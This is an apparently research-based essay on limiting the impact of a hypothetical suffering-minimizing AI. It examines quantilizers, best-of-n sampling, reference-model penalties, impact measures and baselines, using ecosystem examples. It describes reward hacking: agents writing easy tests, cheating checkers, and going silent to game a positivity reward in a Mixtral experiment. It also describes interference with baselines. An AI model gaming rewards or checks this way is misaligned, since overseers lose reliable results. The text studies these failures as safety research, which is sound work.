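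The guarantee for quantilizers assumes that harm is never less than zero. Suppose half of the base plans restore a habitat, worth +100 in ways the score ignores, and the other half destroy one, worth −100. On average, the base plans do no harm. But if the destructive plans score higher, a quantilizer with a q of 1/2 will pick only those and lose 100 every time. Carey shows that when the ignored effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation still has a guarantee. So a designer judging how safe a base distribution is for ecosystems has to add up the damage people do to them, without subtracting the good that people do elsewhere.

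Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. An AI had to drive a car out of a valley, make a robot hop, or play pinball without exploiting a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an ordinary optimizer scored highly while doing badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at the real task. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball.

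### When elimination always scores highest

For a suffering-minimizing AI, it makes sense to assume the worst case, in which eliminating the ecosystem outscores every other plan. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 plans in the base distribution eliminates the ecosystem and that q is 1 in 100. The elimination plans rank highest, so the quantilizer keeps all of them, and they make up (1/10,000) / (1/100), or 1/100, of the plans it keeps. It therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of eliminating the ecosystem, whereas an ordinary optimizer would certainly eliminate it.

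A risk of 1 in 100 adds up if the AI takes it repeatedly. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one elimination is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the base distribution when q stays at 1 in 100. The inputs are invented, but the chances follow from the definition of a quantilizer.

| Share of base plans that eliminate the ecosystem | Chance per decision | Chance over 100 independent decisions |
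|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 or more | certain | certain |

A designer could lower the chance in the second row to 1 in 1,000 per decision, and about 10 percent over 100 decisions, by raising q to 1 in 10, but the AI would then be worse at finding plans that work.

The last row is the most worrying because people often clear land. Suppose the designer builds the base distribution from records of human land use, and 20 percent of the recorded plans clear the habitat. The top 1 percent then consists entirely of clearing plans, so the AI always clears the habitat. This is within the guarantee, because the AI does five times as much harm as the base does and the guarantee allows 100 times as much. A quantilizer protects an ecosystem better when destruction is rarer in the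 base distribution, so records from the wardens of nature reserves would be much safer than records from property developers.

It also isn't enough for plans that eliminate an ecosystem to be rare if plans that partly destroy it are common. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 base plans empties a wetland, 1 in 50 drains half of it, and draining half scores higher than anything except emptying it. An AI that picks at random from the top 1 percent of plans would then drain half the wetland 99 times out of 100. After a few rounds, very little wetland would be left.

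According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A marsh that three ditches together would drain can illustrate why. On any given day, people dig a ditch there with a probability of 1 in 100, so the chance that they dig on three given days in a row is one in a million. If ditches always score highest, a quantilizer that decides one day at a time with a q of 1 in 100 will certainly dig all three. A quantilizer that chooses the whole three-day plan at once will dig them with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Choosing whole plans restores much of the protection, but it requires trustworthy probabilities for those plans, and people have few records of plans that run for decades. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to repeated decisions in another way and proves that computing the resulting behaviour is not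 qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

The same limit applies to helpful plans. Suppose that one base plan in a million treats all the frogs in a region for a deadly fungus. With a q of 1 in 100, the AI will choose that plan at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if it would do more good than any other. An equally rare plan to poison the frogs would face the same limit. Quantilizers restrict actions according to how unusual they are, and almost any ambitious plan to help wild animals is unusual because hardly anyone has tried one. The designer could add frog treatments to the base distribution by hand, but would then have to decide in advance which interventions are good, and the method was appealing because it avoided that.

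### Aiming for enough

Quantilizers are a precise version of satisficing, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficer takes the first action whose score passes a set threshold. If eliminating an ecosystem scores highest, it passes every threshold that any plan can pass, so whether the AI does it depends on the order in which it considers its plans. MIRI discusses the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if its base distribution gives a very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer.

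Aspiration-based designs replace the threshold with a target, and the AI gains nothing by overshooting it. An AI with the target of cutting a forest's suffering by 30 percent has no reason to empty the forest. But it could still reach the target by clearing 30 percent of the trees and everything that lives in them. If the target is an average over possible outcomes, the AI could also meet it by taking a 30 percent chance of killing everything. The designer would need a further rule to make the AI treat the animals rather than clear their habitat, and that rule might well be an impact penalty.

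### The best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling, which is already used with language models, is close to quantilizing. A model writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A comment in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. This is because an answer can be chosen only if the model writes it, and n attempts make any particular answer at most n times as likely to appear. The limit of n corresponds to a quantilizer's limit of 1/q. If 1 in 10,000 plans eliminates the ecosystem and n is 100, the chance of elimination is at most 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, just under 1 in 100.

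Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish the score that the system uses from the true reward, meaning how good the answer really is. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. In practice, it typically rises and then falls. They compare this to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. With more samples, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be one whose score overstates its quality.

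Suppose that in the wetland example, 1 plan in 100 vaccinates the animals, which is worth 1 to the designers, and 1 in 10,000 eliminates them, which is worth −20. All other plans are worth 0, and the AI's score ranks elimination first and vaccination second. The highest-scoring of 10 plans is then worth about 0.08 on average, the highest-scoring of 100 about 0.43, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about −1. A moderate search mostly finds vaccines, while a thorough one finds elimination often enough to outweigh the gains.

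This is about as strong as the case for optimizing less gets, but it is hard to know when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm finds the point where further optimization starts to lower the true reward. However, it needs true rewards as well as the system's own scores, and few people could say what the true reward of a wetland is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to avoid this decline by making the selection pessimistic, and proves in a deliberately simplified model that this improves on plain best-of-n.

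### Penalties for straying from a reference model

Developers also restrain language models during training. A model first learns to predict text, much of it written by people. Reinforcement learning then pushes it towards higher rewards, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original, which serves as the reference model. Khalaf and colleagues write the aim as:

expected reward − (1/λ) × KL(new model; reference model)

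Here λ sets how loose the penalty is, whereas papers on attainable utility preservation use λ for the penalty's strength. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different the two models' choices are. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier each choice has become, averaged over the choices the new model makes, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A model that always did something the reference model does 1 time in 10,000 would have a divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. Best-of-n sampling with n = 100 stays closer to the reference model, with a divergence of at most about 3.6 nats, according to the bound log n − (n − 1)/n given in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025).

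The best solution multiplies each choice's probability under the reference model by e^(λ × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the rewards, but this solution also depends on their size. Suppose elimination has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and every other choice has a reward of 0. If λ times the reward for elimination is 5, the AI eliminates the ecosystem about 1.5 percent of the time. If the reward is twice as large, the figure is 69 percent. The reward could easily double if the AI decided to include beetles in its estimate of the suffering in a forest.

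Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of loosening the penalty depends on how often the reward is wildly wrong. If huge errors are rare enough, a looser penalty leads to better results. If the errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that huge ones are not so rare, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured did not seem to have heavy-tailed errors. Estimates of wild animal suffering might, because one plan could affect a few dozen deer and another several billion insects, and any mistake about whether insects suffer grows with their number.

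### What an imitation can't rule out

There is a deeper problem if the reference model is only an imitation of the people the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that such a penalty can fail even if those people would never do anything terrible. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.)

Suppose, to adapt their argument, that the reference model learned from park rangers who would never harm a wetland, and that the AI then gets control of a fleet of pesticide drones, which no ranger has ever had. The rangers' records are equally consistent with two theories. In the first, rangers keep behaving as they always have, and in the second, they do so only until the drones arrive and then minimize suffering by any means available. A careful predictor therefore has to give the second theory some probability. If its extra clause takes only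 20 bits to state, it gets roughly a millionth of the weight of the first. The total penalty for acting on it is then at most about 14 nats. The penalty applies only once, because killing everything then counts as something the rangers might have done.

More training data doesn't help much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty depends on how long it takes to describe the objective and the new event, and not directly on the amount of data. As the data grows, simple events that have never happened become harder to find, but only extremely slowly.

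Their proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so they also tested part of the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An AI agent played a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral, and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Over a whole conversation, the agent could move away from Mixtral's normal behaviour by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats.

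With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half a point. The first few silences used most of the budget, and later ones used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and chose the original model's over the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time.

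The result is not catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues say their systems were too weak to show the full failure. But the result is uncomfortably like an empty wetland, because the agent learned that a student who says nothing never says anything unhappy. It learned this despite a penalty meant to keep it talking like a normal teacher.

They propose a more pessimistic imitation. For each action, the AI considers several plausible theories of how the trusted people behave and uses the lowest probability any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the AI asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the AI is never more likely to take an action than the trusted people are. In the drone example, it would ask a ranger what to do. Nobody yet knows how to build this efficiently, and the AI would sometimes have to wait for a human.

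The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has a lot to lose and little to gain from trying anything new. When its expectations drop below a fixed level, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a human. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimizing never causes an event with a simple description until a mentor has caused it first. The agent also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, while needing mentors less and less often.

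The guarantee covers only the agent being the first to do something, so it no longer applies to draining marshes once a mentor has drained one. It also keeps the agent from vaccinating wild frogs if no mentor has ever done so. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good new events from bad ones. Their agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

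Reference-model penalties remain standard in training from human feedback, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), but researchers disagree about using them to train models to reason. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some recent work drops the penalty because it holds back long chains of reasoning. The penalty also has the same weakness as a quantilizer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that, when models learn to cheat an automatic checker, the penalty limits how far their behaviour moves but not in which direction. The risk of cheating is sure to stay small only if the reference model rarely cheats and the new model stays close to it.

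### Less search or a shorter horizon

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's survey of safety methods, concludes that quantilizers and satisficers restrict all of an AI's planning and would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. An AI that picks at random from the top 10 percent of plans gives up quality on every task, including the great majority where the best plan is harmless. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a supporter of risk-averse AI in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

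DeepMind's survey is more favorable to limiting how far ahead the AI plans, though it notes that this also reduces performance. Its main example is a coding agent that writes its own tests. If training rewards the agent for the final result, it may learn to write easy tests so that its code will pass them later. The method in *MONA* (2025) removes this incentive by preventing later results from affecting the reward for earlier steps. Instead, an overseer rates each step by how sensible it looks. *MONA* presents the length of the planning horizon as an adjustable trade-off between safety and performance, but offers no guarantee that a short-sighted agent won't stumble on a harmful strategy.

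Like a low discount factor, a short horizon can protect an ecosystem if killing the animals causes a lot of suffering up front. In the earlier example, where elimination causes 50 units of suffering at once and then prevents one unit per step, an AI that counts only the next 30 steps would leave the ecosystem alone. A vaccination campaign that causes 5 units of stress at once and prevents 0.2 units per step would pay off after 25 steps, so the same AI would vaccinate. With a horizon of 10 steps it would do neither, and with a horizon of 100 it would eliminate the ecosystem. But if a quick poison caused only 5 units of suffering, elimination would pay off after 5 steps, and the AI with the 30-step horizon would use it.

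A short horizon protects less against slow damage. Suppose an AI lowers the water in a marsh to kill the snails that carry a parasite, and the marsh dries out over the next 20 years. A far-sighted suffering-minimizing AI might choose this plan because the marsh will die, while a short-sighted one would choose it to kill the snails, and the marsh would die anyway. *MONA* argues that stumbling on a harmful strategy is much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right for cheating on tests. In ecology, however, much of the damage comes from people who were only trying to drain a field or get rid of a pest.

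The overseer's approval could make up for this, because a human can look 20 years ahead even if the AI doesn't. An ecologist would probably refuse to let the AI lower the water, but a vet who knew only about the parasite might well agree to it.

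## The case that restraint blocks help as well as harm

The ecologist and the vet would both judge whether a change to the marsh was good. An impact penalty depends on how much an action changes, regardless of whether the change is good, much as a quantilizer's protection depends on how rare the action is. People who take the third view think this is a serious flaw, because helping wild animals on a large scale requires changing a great deal.

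The same difficulty arises when the task is to help people. *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post about one way of defining side effects, quotes an example from Taylor and colleagues in which an AI must build a house for a homeless family. The AI shouldn't pull down the neighbours' houses for materials, but its designers can't simply tell it to avoid large effects, because they want the house to transform the family's life.

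### Neutral, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that an impact measure can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI able to do what people want it for, all at once. He thought researchers had concentrated on the first two goals and would eventually have to face a strong trade-off with usefulness.

An impact penalty should prevent catastrophes, leave the AI useful, and not require designers to know what people value. Any two of these goals are easy to achieve without the third. Suppose an AI can earn at most 1 point from its task and gets 0 for doing nothing. A designer who knows nothing about human values can add a penalty of 2 to every action except doing nothing. The AI will then cause no catastrophe, but it will never do anything useful either. With no penalty, the AI is useful but unsafe. A complete account of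 human values would make it both safe and useful, but would also make an impact measure unnecessary.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, illustrates Shah's argument. In a world where people cared enormously about never losing to a machine, the same program making the same moves would be a catastrophe. An objective impact measure has to give it the same penalty in both worlds, so it either blocks a harmless program in ours or allows a catastrophe in the other.

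Turner, who developed AUP, answered that people who lose to a program can still win later, if only by switching it off. Real catastrophes, unlike harmless events, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, so a measure of lost ability could separate the two without a list of values. On this view, the measure works if people can recover from whatever the AI does.

That seems a good answer for Go, but a weaker one for suffering. If an AI lets a disease spread among foxes and the population later recovers, the foxes that died still suffered. And some disagreements about nature have nothing to do with lost ability. Two wetlands could have the same species and the same possible futures, but most of the animals in one might have good lives while most of those in the other have bad ones. Emptying either wetland would rule out the same number of states, so a penalty that simply counts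 states would be the same for both, even though anyone who cares about the animals would think the two cases very different.

A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post about AUP, doubted that an agent with this penalty could do anything useful. Turner held that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP rules out entirely, rather than just some ways of reaching it. AUP agents completed all five tasks on the small boards, which supports him. Reducing wild animal suffering might be such a goal, if every way of doing it on a large scale has a large impact.

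### Good side effects

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions make the same product, but some release poison and others release something harmless, such as oxygen. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the AI will choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen.

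Changing the penalty weight doesn't help. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points, but one releases 2 tonnes of poison and the other releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of β points per tonne, the poisonous reaction scores 10 − 2β and the harmless one scores 10 − 5β. The poisonous reaction scores higher for every β above zero, so no penalty makes the AI choose the oxygen. Once β passes 5, both reactions score below zero and the AI shuts the plant down.

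An impact penalty based on the number of animals changed would penalise vaccinating 100,000 foxes more heavily than poisoning 500 frogs in a pond.

Lindner and colleagues also worry about losing benefits that nobody asked for. If the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while running the plant, people would want it to do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. They admit that very good surprises may be unlikely. A suffering-minimizing AI's task is to help animals, so a vaccine would at least earn some reward to weigh against its penalty. But eliminating ecosystems would also earn reward, probably more than the vaccine would.

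One remedy is for the designer to choose several sources of value, such as the health of the foxes and the number of ground-nesting birds, and measure impact as a weighted sum of the gains and losses in each. Improvements could then count in the AI's favour. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer would have to get these values roughly right for every possible state of the world, which is the problem the penalty was meant to avoid.

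They also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask a human, instead of subtracting it from the reward. This seems more promising for wildlife, since someone could approve the vaccine and refuse the poison. A reader of Schimpf and Fluri's *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (2022) proposed something similar, and the reply was that nearly every decision involves some conflict, so the AI might refer almost all decisions to people. Those people would also have to understand the plan, and few could say what a contraceptive campaign would do to a forest over 20 years.

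Schimpf and Fluri go further than Lindner and colleagues by requiring that a method for limiting side effects leave some high-impact actions possible. They examined relative reachability, AUP and a related method that rewards an agent for staying able to do future tasks. None of the three distinguishes good high-impact actions from bad ones. A designer can exempt a particular action by rewarding it heavily, but nobody can list every drastic action that might become necessary.

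Schimpf and Fluri's example is an AI that has to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, to stop someone from building a dangerous rival. Many people would want an impact penalty to prevent that, whatever the AI's reasons. Vaccinating foxes would be a less alarming example of help that a penalty could block. Schimpf and Fluri offer arguments but no experiments, and they accept that their requirement may conflict with what others want from advanced AI.

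### Four ways to help wild animals

The conflict would matter less if small interventions were enough to help animals. Katz argues that they usually aren't, because where so many young are born, rescuing one animal leaves less food for the others. People already accept this about stray cats. Feeding them alone lets the population grow until food runs short again, while neutering reduces the number of kittens and leaves more food for each cat. Katz concludes that effective help has to change conditions across an ecosystem. If so, an impact penalty may mostly allow the kinds of help that don't work.

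How much a penalty would block depends on which changes it counts. Relative reachability penalizes irreversible change, while some other penalties count every departure from the baseline, even those that are easy to reverse. AUP, which also counts gains, falls in between. The table applies both kinds of penalty to four interventions that Katz discusses. The judgements about penalties are inferences from the definitions, not experimental results.

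| Intervention | Can people undo it? | How much does it change? | Penalty on irreversible change | Penalty on all change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabies vaccination | Mostly, unless the virus dies out everywhere | Many animals over a wide area | Low | High |
| Fertility control | Yes, while enough animals can still breed | Potentially whole populations | Low | High |
| Removing warble flies | Not if the species dies out everywhere | One small parasite and its hosts | High | Moderate |
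| Self-spreading gene drive | Not reliably | Potentially a species' whole range | High | High |

Rabies causes severe neurological symptoms for up to two weeks. People have already vaccinated wild animals against it, though to protect humans, and Katz reports relatively mild ecological effects. If vaccination stopped, animals without immunity would be born and the virus could return from elsewhere, so a penalty on irreversible change would be low. Only a penalty on all change would be likely to block the vaccine. However, if the virus were wiped out worldwide, relative reachability would treat its extinction as a loss.

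The benefit of a vaccine is also uncertain. Disease often helps limit a population, so the survivors may multiply until hunger or another disease limits them instead. Katz expects an overall gain if the vaccine targets one of the worst diseases, but he would combine many interventions with fertility control.

A wild animal population can recover after a contraception campaign ends, but a discounted reachability measure still penalizes the delay. Suppose a herd would take five years to return to its full size and the discount factor is 0.9 per year. The reachability of the full herd then falls from 1 to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Without discounting, it stays at 1 as long as the herd is certain to recover.

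A suffering-minimizing AI could use contraceptives to reduce a herd of 2,000 deer to 20 and keep it there indefinitely. As long as those 20 could rebuild the herd, an undiscounted penalty on irreversible change would be close to zero. If the AI did the same to every species in the forest, it would come very close to eliminating the ecosystem, with 99 percent of the animals gone, and still keep nearly all its options open. A penalty on all change might prevent this, but would probably also block an ordinary contraceptive campaign.

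An impact penalty could also block changes that might help animals, such as eradicating warble flies. The larvae burrow under the skin of cattle and deer and move through the flesh, which causes great discomfort but doesn't kill the host. The flies make up little of an ecosystem's biomass and depend on particular hosts. Farmers have largely rid domestic herds of them, mainly with insecticides, and Katz says that no wider ecological damage followed. He therefore thinks removing them from the wild might be worth the risk, perhaps with vaccines or gene drives. But extinction is irreversible, and a penalty strict enough to prevent every extinction would protect the flies and leave deer to suffer from them.

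Gene drives are the riskiest of the four. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its young. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so more than half of them inherit it, and in the ideal case all of them do. In the simplest model, where copying is perfect, mating is random and the gene does the animals no harm, the share of gene copies without the drive is squared in every generation. If 99 percent lack the drive at the start, the share after n generations is:

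share without the drive = 0.99^(2ⁿ)

If carriers pass it to all their offspring, a gene drive that starts at 1 percent of copies can exceed 99 percent after nine generations. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 percent. A few released animals could spread lower fertility through a whole species this way, but a mistake would spread too. Researchers could release a second drive to reverse the genetic change, but other species might die out first. Either kind of penalty would therefore count heavily against a self-spreading drive.

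Here a penalty might do some good without blocking help altogether. Katz describes "daisy-chain" gene drives, which die out after a set number of generations, and "underdominance" drives, which spread only once enough animals carry them and so are less likely to reach neighbouring populations. If one of these could do most of the good of an unlimited drive, a moderate penalty would push the AI towards it, much as a penalty makes a robot walk around a vase instead of knocking it over.

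### Why some people would welcome the block

The argument so far assumes that large interventions would help. Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, accept that people have a reason to prevent suffering in nature, but argue that with ecosystems we have "no reason to predict that interventions would reduce, rather than exacerbate, suffering." If they are right, a penalty that blocks large interventions does little harm, because nobody could have known those interventions would help.

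As Katz summarizes their case, ecologists lack tested models of what such interventions would do. A change to one species affects others in ways that are hard to trace, and a warming climate makes prediction harder still. An intervention could also reduce an ecosystem's diversity and leave it less able to recover from shocks. Katz adds that even if people could predict the outcome, they would struggle to evaluate it because they know so little about what animals feel. When wolves disappeared from Yellowstone National Park and later returned, so many species gained or lost that nobody can say whether the wolves made animals' lives better or worse overall.

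Plenty of history supports this caution. Settlers brought rabbits to New Zealand for food and sport, the rabbits ate the farmers' pasture, and people then introduced stoats, which preyed on native birds. Katz replies that these schemes never aimed to improve animals' lives, so they are weak evidence about schemes that would. He also notes that their effect on animal welfare, as opposed to biodiversity, is unknown. Both replies seem fair, but they only weaken the evidence that interventions do harm, and don't show that anyone can predict the results of a good one.

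An impact penalty is still more restrictive than Delon and Purves. They want researchers to build models that predict how an intervention would affect biodiversity, ecosystem function and the animals' well-being, and they think good models could justify acting. A penalty on change wouldn't fall as the models improved, so an AI that could reliably predict a vaccine's benefits would receive the same penalty as one that was guessing, unless its designers lowered the penalty's weight.

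Uncertainty is also a poor defence against elimination. An AI may have little idea how contraception would affect a forest's insects over 50 years, but it can be fairly sure that a site covered in thick concrete would contain hardly any animals and so hardly any suffering, though neighbouring land could be affected. For an AI that counts only suffering, doubts about subtle help could make destruction more attractive by comparison.

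In *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, Sandler and Palmer (2025) describe a similar danger in human arguments. If wild animals' lives are very bad, people can't do much to improve them, and welfare matters more than any other value in nature, then it seems to follow that fewer wild animals would be better, and that the enormous decline in wild vertebrates over the past 50 years was good. Sandler and Palmer present this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which discredits a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. A person who reaches that conclusion may go back and question the premises, but a suffering-minimizing AI would have no reason to, because nothing in its objective makes the conclusion absurd.

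Sandler and Palmer, who review the debate without taking a side, trace the wider conflict to what conservationists are trying to protect. Predation, hunger and competition are essential to natural processes, and they are also major sources of suffering. Current proposals for helping wild animals, such as vaccination and fertility control, are fairly modest, but some philosophers hope eventually to redesign whole ecosystems. Martha Nussbaum has called the goal "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just". Ideas for doing this include feeding predators synthetic meat or altering their genes so that they no longer hunt. Sandler and Palmer doubt that the result would still be a working ecosystem and compare it to a large zoo.

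Other critics object even to interventions that would work. Some regard wild animals as independent communities that people have no right to reorganize, and some think it arrogant for a small group of humans to decide how animals should live. Many environmental ethicists value an ecosystem for its history, its beauty or its place in a culture, and refuse to reduce that value to how the animals feel. All of these critics would see it as a merit if an impact penalty stopped an AI from redesigning a forest.

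But an impact penalty could also discourage conservation work. Conservationists in New Zealand have killed large numbers of rats, stoats and possums to protect native wildlife, which drastically changes the places where those animals live. Depending on the baseline, a penalty could discourage that campaign as strongly as a campaign for animal welfare. It could also discourage an AI from rescuing a species that was already declining. Someone who values nature would have reasons to treat these cases differently, but the penalty doesn't account for those reasons.

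### A price for losing ways to help

Katz looks for a position between leaving nature alone and trying to redesign it. He starts from welfare, and he doesn't think uncertainty by itself is a reason to do nothing. People accept risky policies when a problem is bad enough, as many did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. But he worries about damage that nobody can repair. He compares species, soils and the structure of ecosystems to Lego pieces. Future generations will probably know much more about building ecosystems in which animals live well, but they won't be able to use any pieces that have been lost.

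He therefore adds a charge that he calls an irreversibility premium. The formula in his thesis is:

expected welfare = W(s) − λ × (irreversibility premium)

W(s) is the expected welfare from an action s, and λ is the risk that the action causes irreversible ecological change. (Papers on AUP use λ for the penalty weight instead.) The premium is the future benefit that people would lose if the change happened. An action with small ecological risks can go ahead for a moderate gain, but a riskier one needs a much larger gain.

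Suppose, using made-up numbers, that removing warble flies everywhere would add 10 units of welfare but carry a 90 percent risk of losing something worth 2 units to future efforts. The expected value is 10 − 0.9 × 2 = 8.2 units, so the plan looks good. Removing most predators might add 50 units but carry a 60 percent risk of losing ecological resources worth 200. The expected value of that plan is 50 − 0.6 × 200 = −70 units.

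Katz's conclusions follow this pattern, although he doesn't put numbers on them. He favours action against the cruellest diseases and against parasites whose disappearance would hardly affect anything else. He also sees promise in cities, because people have already disturbed them heavily and few of their species live only there. He sees promise too in "ecological islands", areas cut off by water or animal-proof fences, where researchers could test bolder interventions with little risk of their spreading. He thinks managers could also steer some landscapes towards ecosystems where animals fare better. For the foreseeable future, he rules out eradicating most predators or using gene drives to alter whole ecosystems, but he would allow small, contained trials of safer drives.

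In a separate chapter, Katz argues that killing animals to control or eradicate a population seriously harms them and violates their basic rights. This objection doesn't depend on the premium, so it would count against many forms of elimination even if they closed off no useful options. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), a revised version of his argument, calls for caution about ecological changes that reduce welfare as well as irreversible ones, so even a reversible disturbance can count against a plan if it leaves animals worse off.

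The premium resembles an impact penalty, but AUP and relative reachability measure the AI's own options, while Katz asks what people could still do for animals. An AI that lost its pesticide drones would have fewer options, but the animals' prospects might be no worse. Losing a species that the AI had no use for could matter a great deal.

Katz also gives species different weights. He thinks beavers are likely to be useful in the flourishing ecosystems of the future because they create habitat for many other species and do little direct harm. He gives much less weight to *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, because other species could probably fill its ecological role.

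Relative reachability in its basic form has no such weights. Suppose a description of the world records only which of 10 species exist, so that there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and the AI could reach all of them if it did nothing for now. Permanently losing any one species makes half of those states unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2 whether the species is the beaver or the warble fly. Losing all 10 leaves only one state reachable, and the penalty is 1,023/1,024, just under twice the penalty for losing the fly alone.

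In Shah's terms, Katz gives up objectivity to get more safety and usefulness. His approach requires someone to judge what each species might contribute to animals' lives, and he admits that the data for this don't exist, so any decision in the near future would rest on best guesses. He also thinks it is probably impossible to state exactly how much benefit justifies a given risk. A wildlife manager can work without an exact figure by starting with the clearest cases, but a powerful AI would need one, and if it set that figure a little too low, it might do something that no one could reverse.

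The premium also depends on what the AI counts as welfare. An AI that counts only suffering would see no option value in keeping a wetland's animals, so it would set the premium for eliminating them at zero if it could make sure they never came back.

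## Which baseline decides what counts as the AI's impact

An impact penalty compares the world with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the formula that measures the difference. If an AI fells a forest that loggers would have felled by now anyway, the penalty might be huge when the baseline is the world on the day the AI started work, but zero when the baseline is the world as it would be now without the AI.

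Researchers mostly discuss three baselines: the world as the AI found it, the world as it would be if the AI had never acted, and the world as it would be if the AI had skipped its latest action. They found a fault in each of the first two through experiments in small gridworlds, and found other faults in the third through thought experiments. The definitions make it fairly easy to work out what would happen in an ecosystem under each baseline.

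### The world as the AI found it

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when someone switched the AI on. The designer needs only a record of that moment, not a forecast, which is an advantage in a place as unpredictable as a forest. This baseline also works well when the AI is the only thing changing the world.

Krakovna and colleagues used a board called Sushi to test what happens when it isn't. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person at the end eats it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can walk there without touching the sushi, or step into the sushi's square and push the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of moves.

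An agent without a penalty mostly left the sushi alone, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means taking the dish off the belt. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or AUP scored 0. Once the person eats the sushi, it can't be brought back, so these agents lowered their penalty by taking the dish before the person could eat it. This is called interference, which means preventing changes that would have happened without the AI in order to lower the penalty.

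The cruder unreachability penalty passed the test only because it was always at its maximum, as it was on the board with the box, and so didn't affect the agent's choices.

Turner and colleagues found the same fault in their own gridworld, where an AUP agent with a starting-state baseline stopped a pallet on its way to a person. They note that this baseline can penalize an agent even for the movement of a clock's hands.

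Ecosystems change on their own. Ponds slowly fill with silt and turn into marsh and then woodland, a process ecologists call succession. Each stage is further from the pond of day one, so an AI penalized for changes from that starting state has a reason to keep dredging. Swallows leave in autumn, and if the penalty counts every change, the AI has a reason to net them before they go. A penalty on irreversible change alone would let them leave, because they come back in spring. Species also sometimes die out without human involvement. Extinction is irreversible, so either kind of penalty gives the AI a reason to step in, whether the species is a songbird or a parasite.

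The AI's start date also matters more than it should. Suppose a deadly fungus reaches a population of frogs in May. If the AI started in April, curing the frogs brings the world back towards the baseline, but if it started in June, the fungus is part of the baseline and a penalty on all change discourages the cure. Likewise, if developers drained a marsh the year before the AI started, the baseline is a dry field, and the AI has a reason to keep the drainage ditches clear if the water starts coming back.

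In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) drop this baseline because so much stagnation doesn't seem desirable in the real world. But it is the strictest of the three against eliminating ecosystems. An AI that emptied a forest would keep being penalised because the forest would still differ from how it was on day one, even if loggers would have arrived the following year. The AI would also be penalised if the loggers emptied the forest themselves, which gives it a reason to stop them. Conservationists might welcome that, but the AI would have the same reason to stop a farmer ploughing a meadow.

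### The world without the AI

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted. In that world the person still eats the sushi and the swallows still leave, so the AI gains nothing by preventing either. Every penalty with this baseline scored close to the maximum on the Sushi board.

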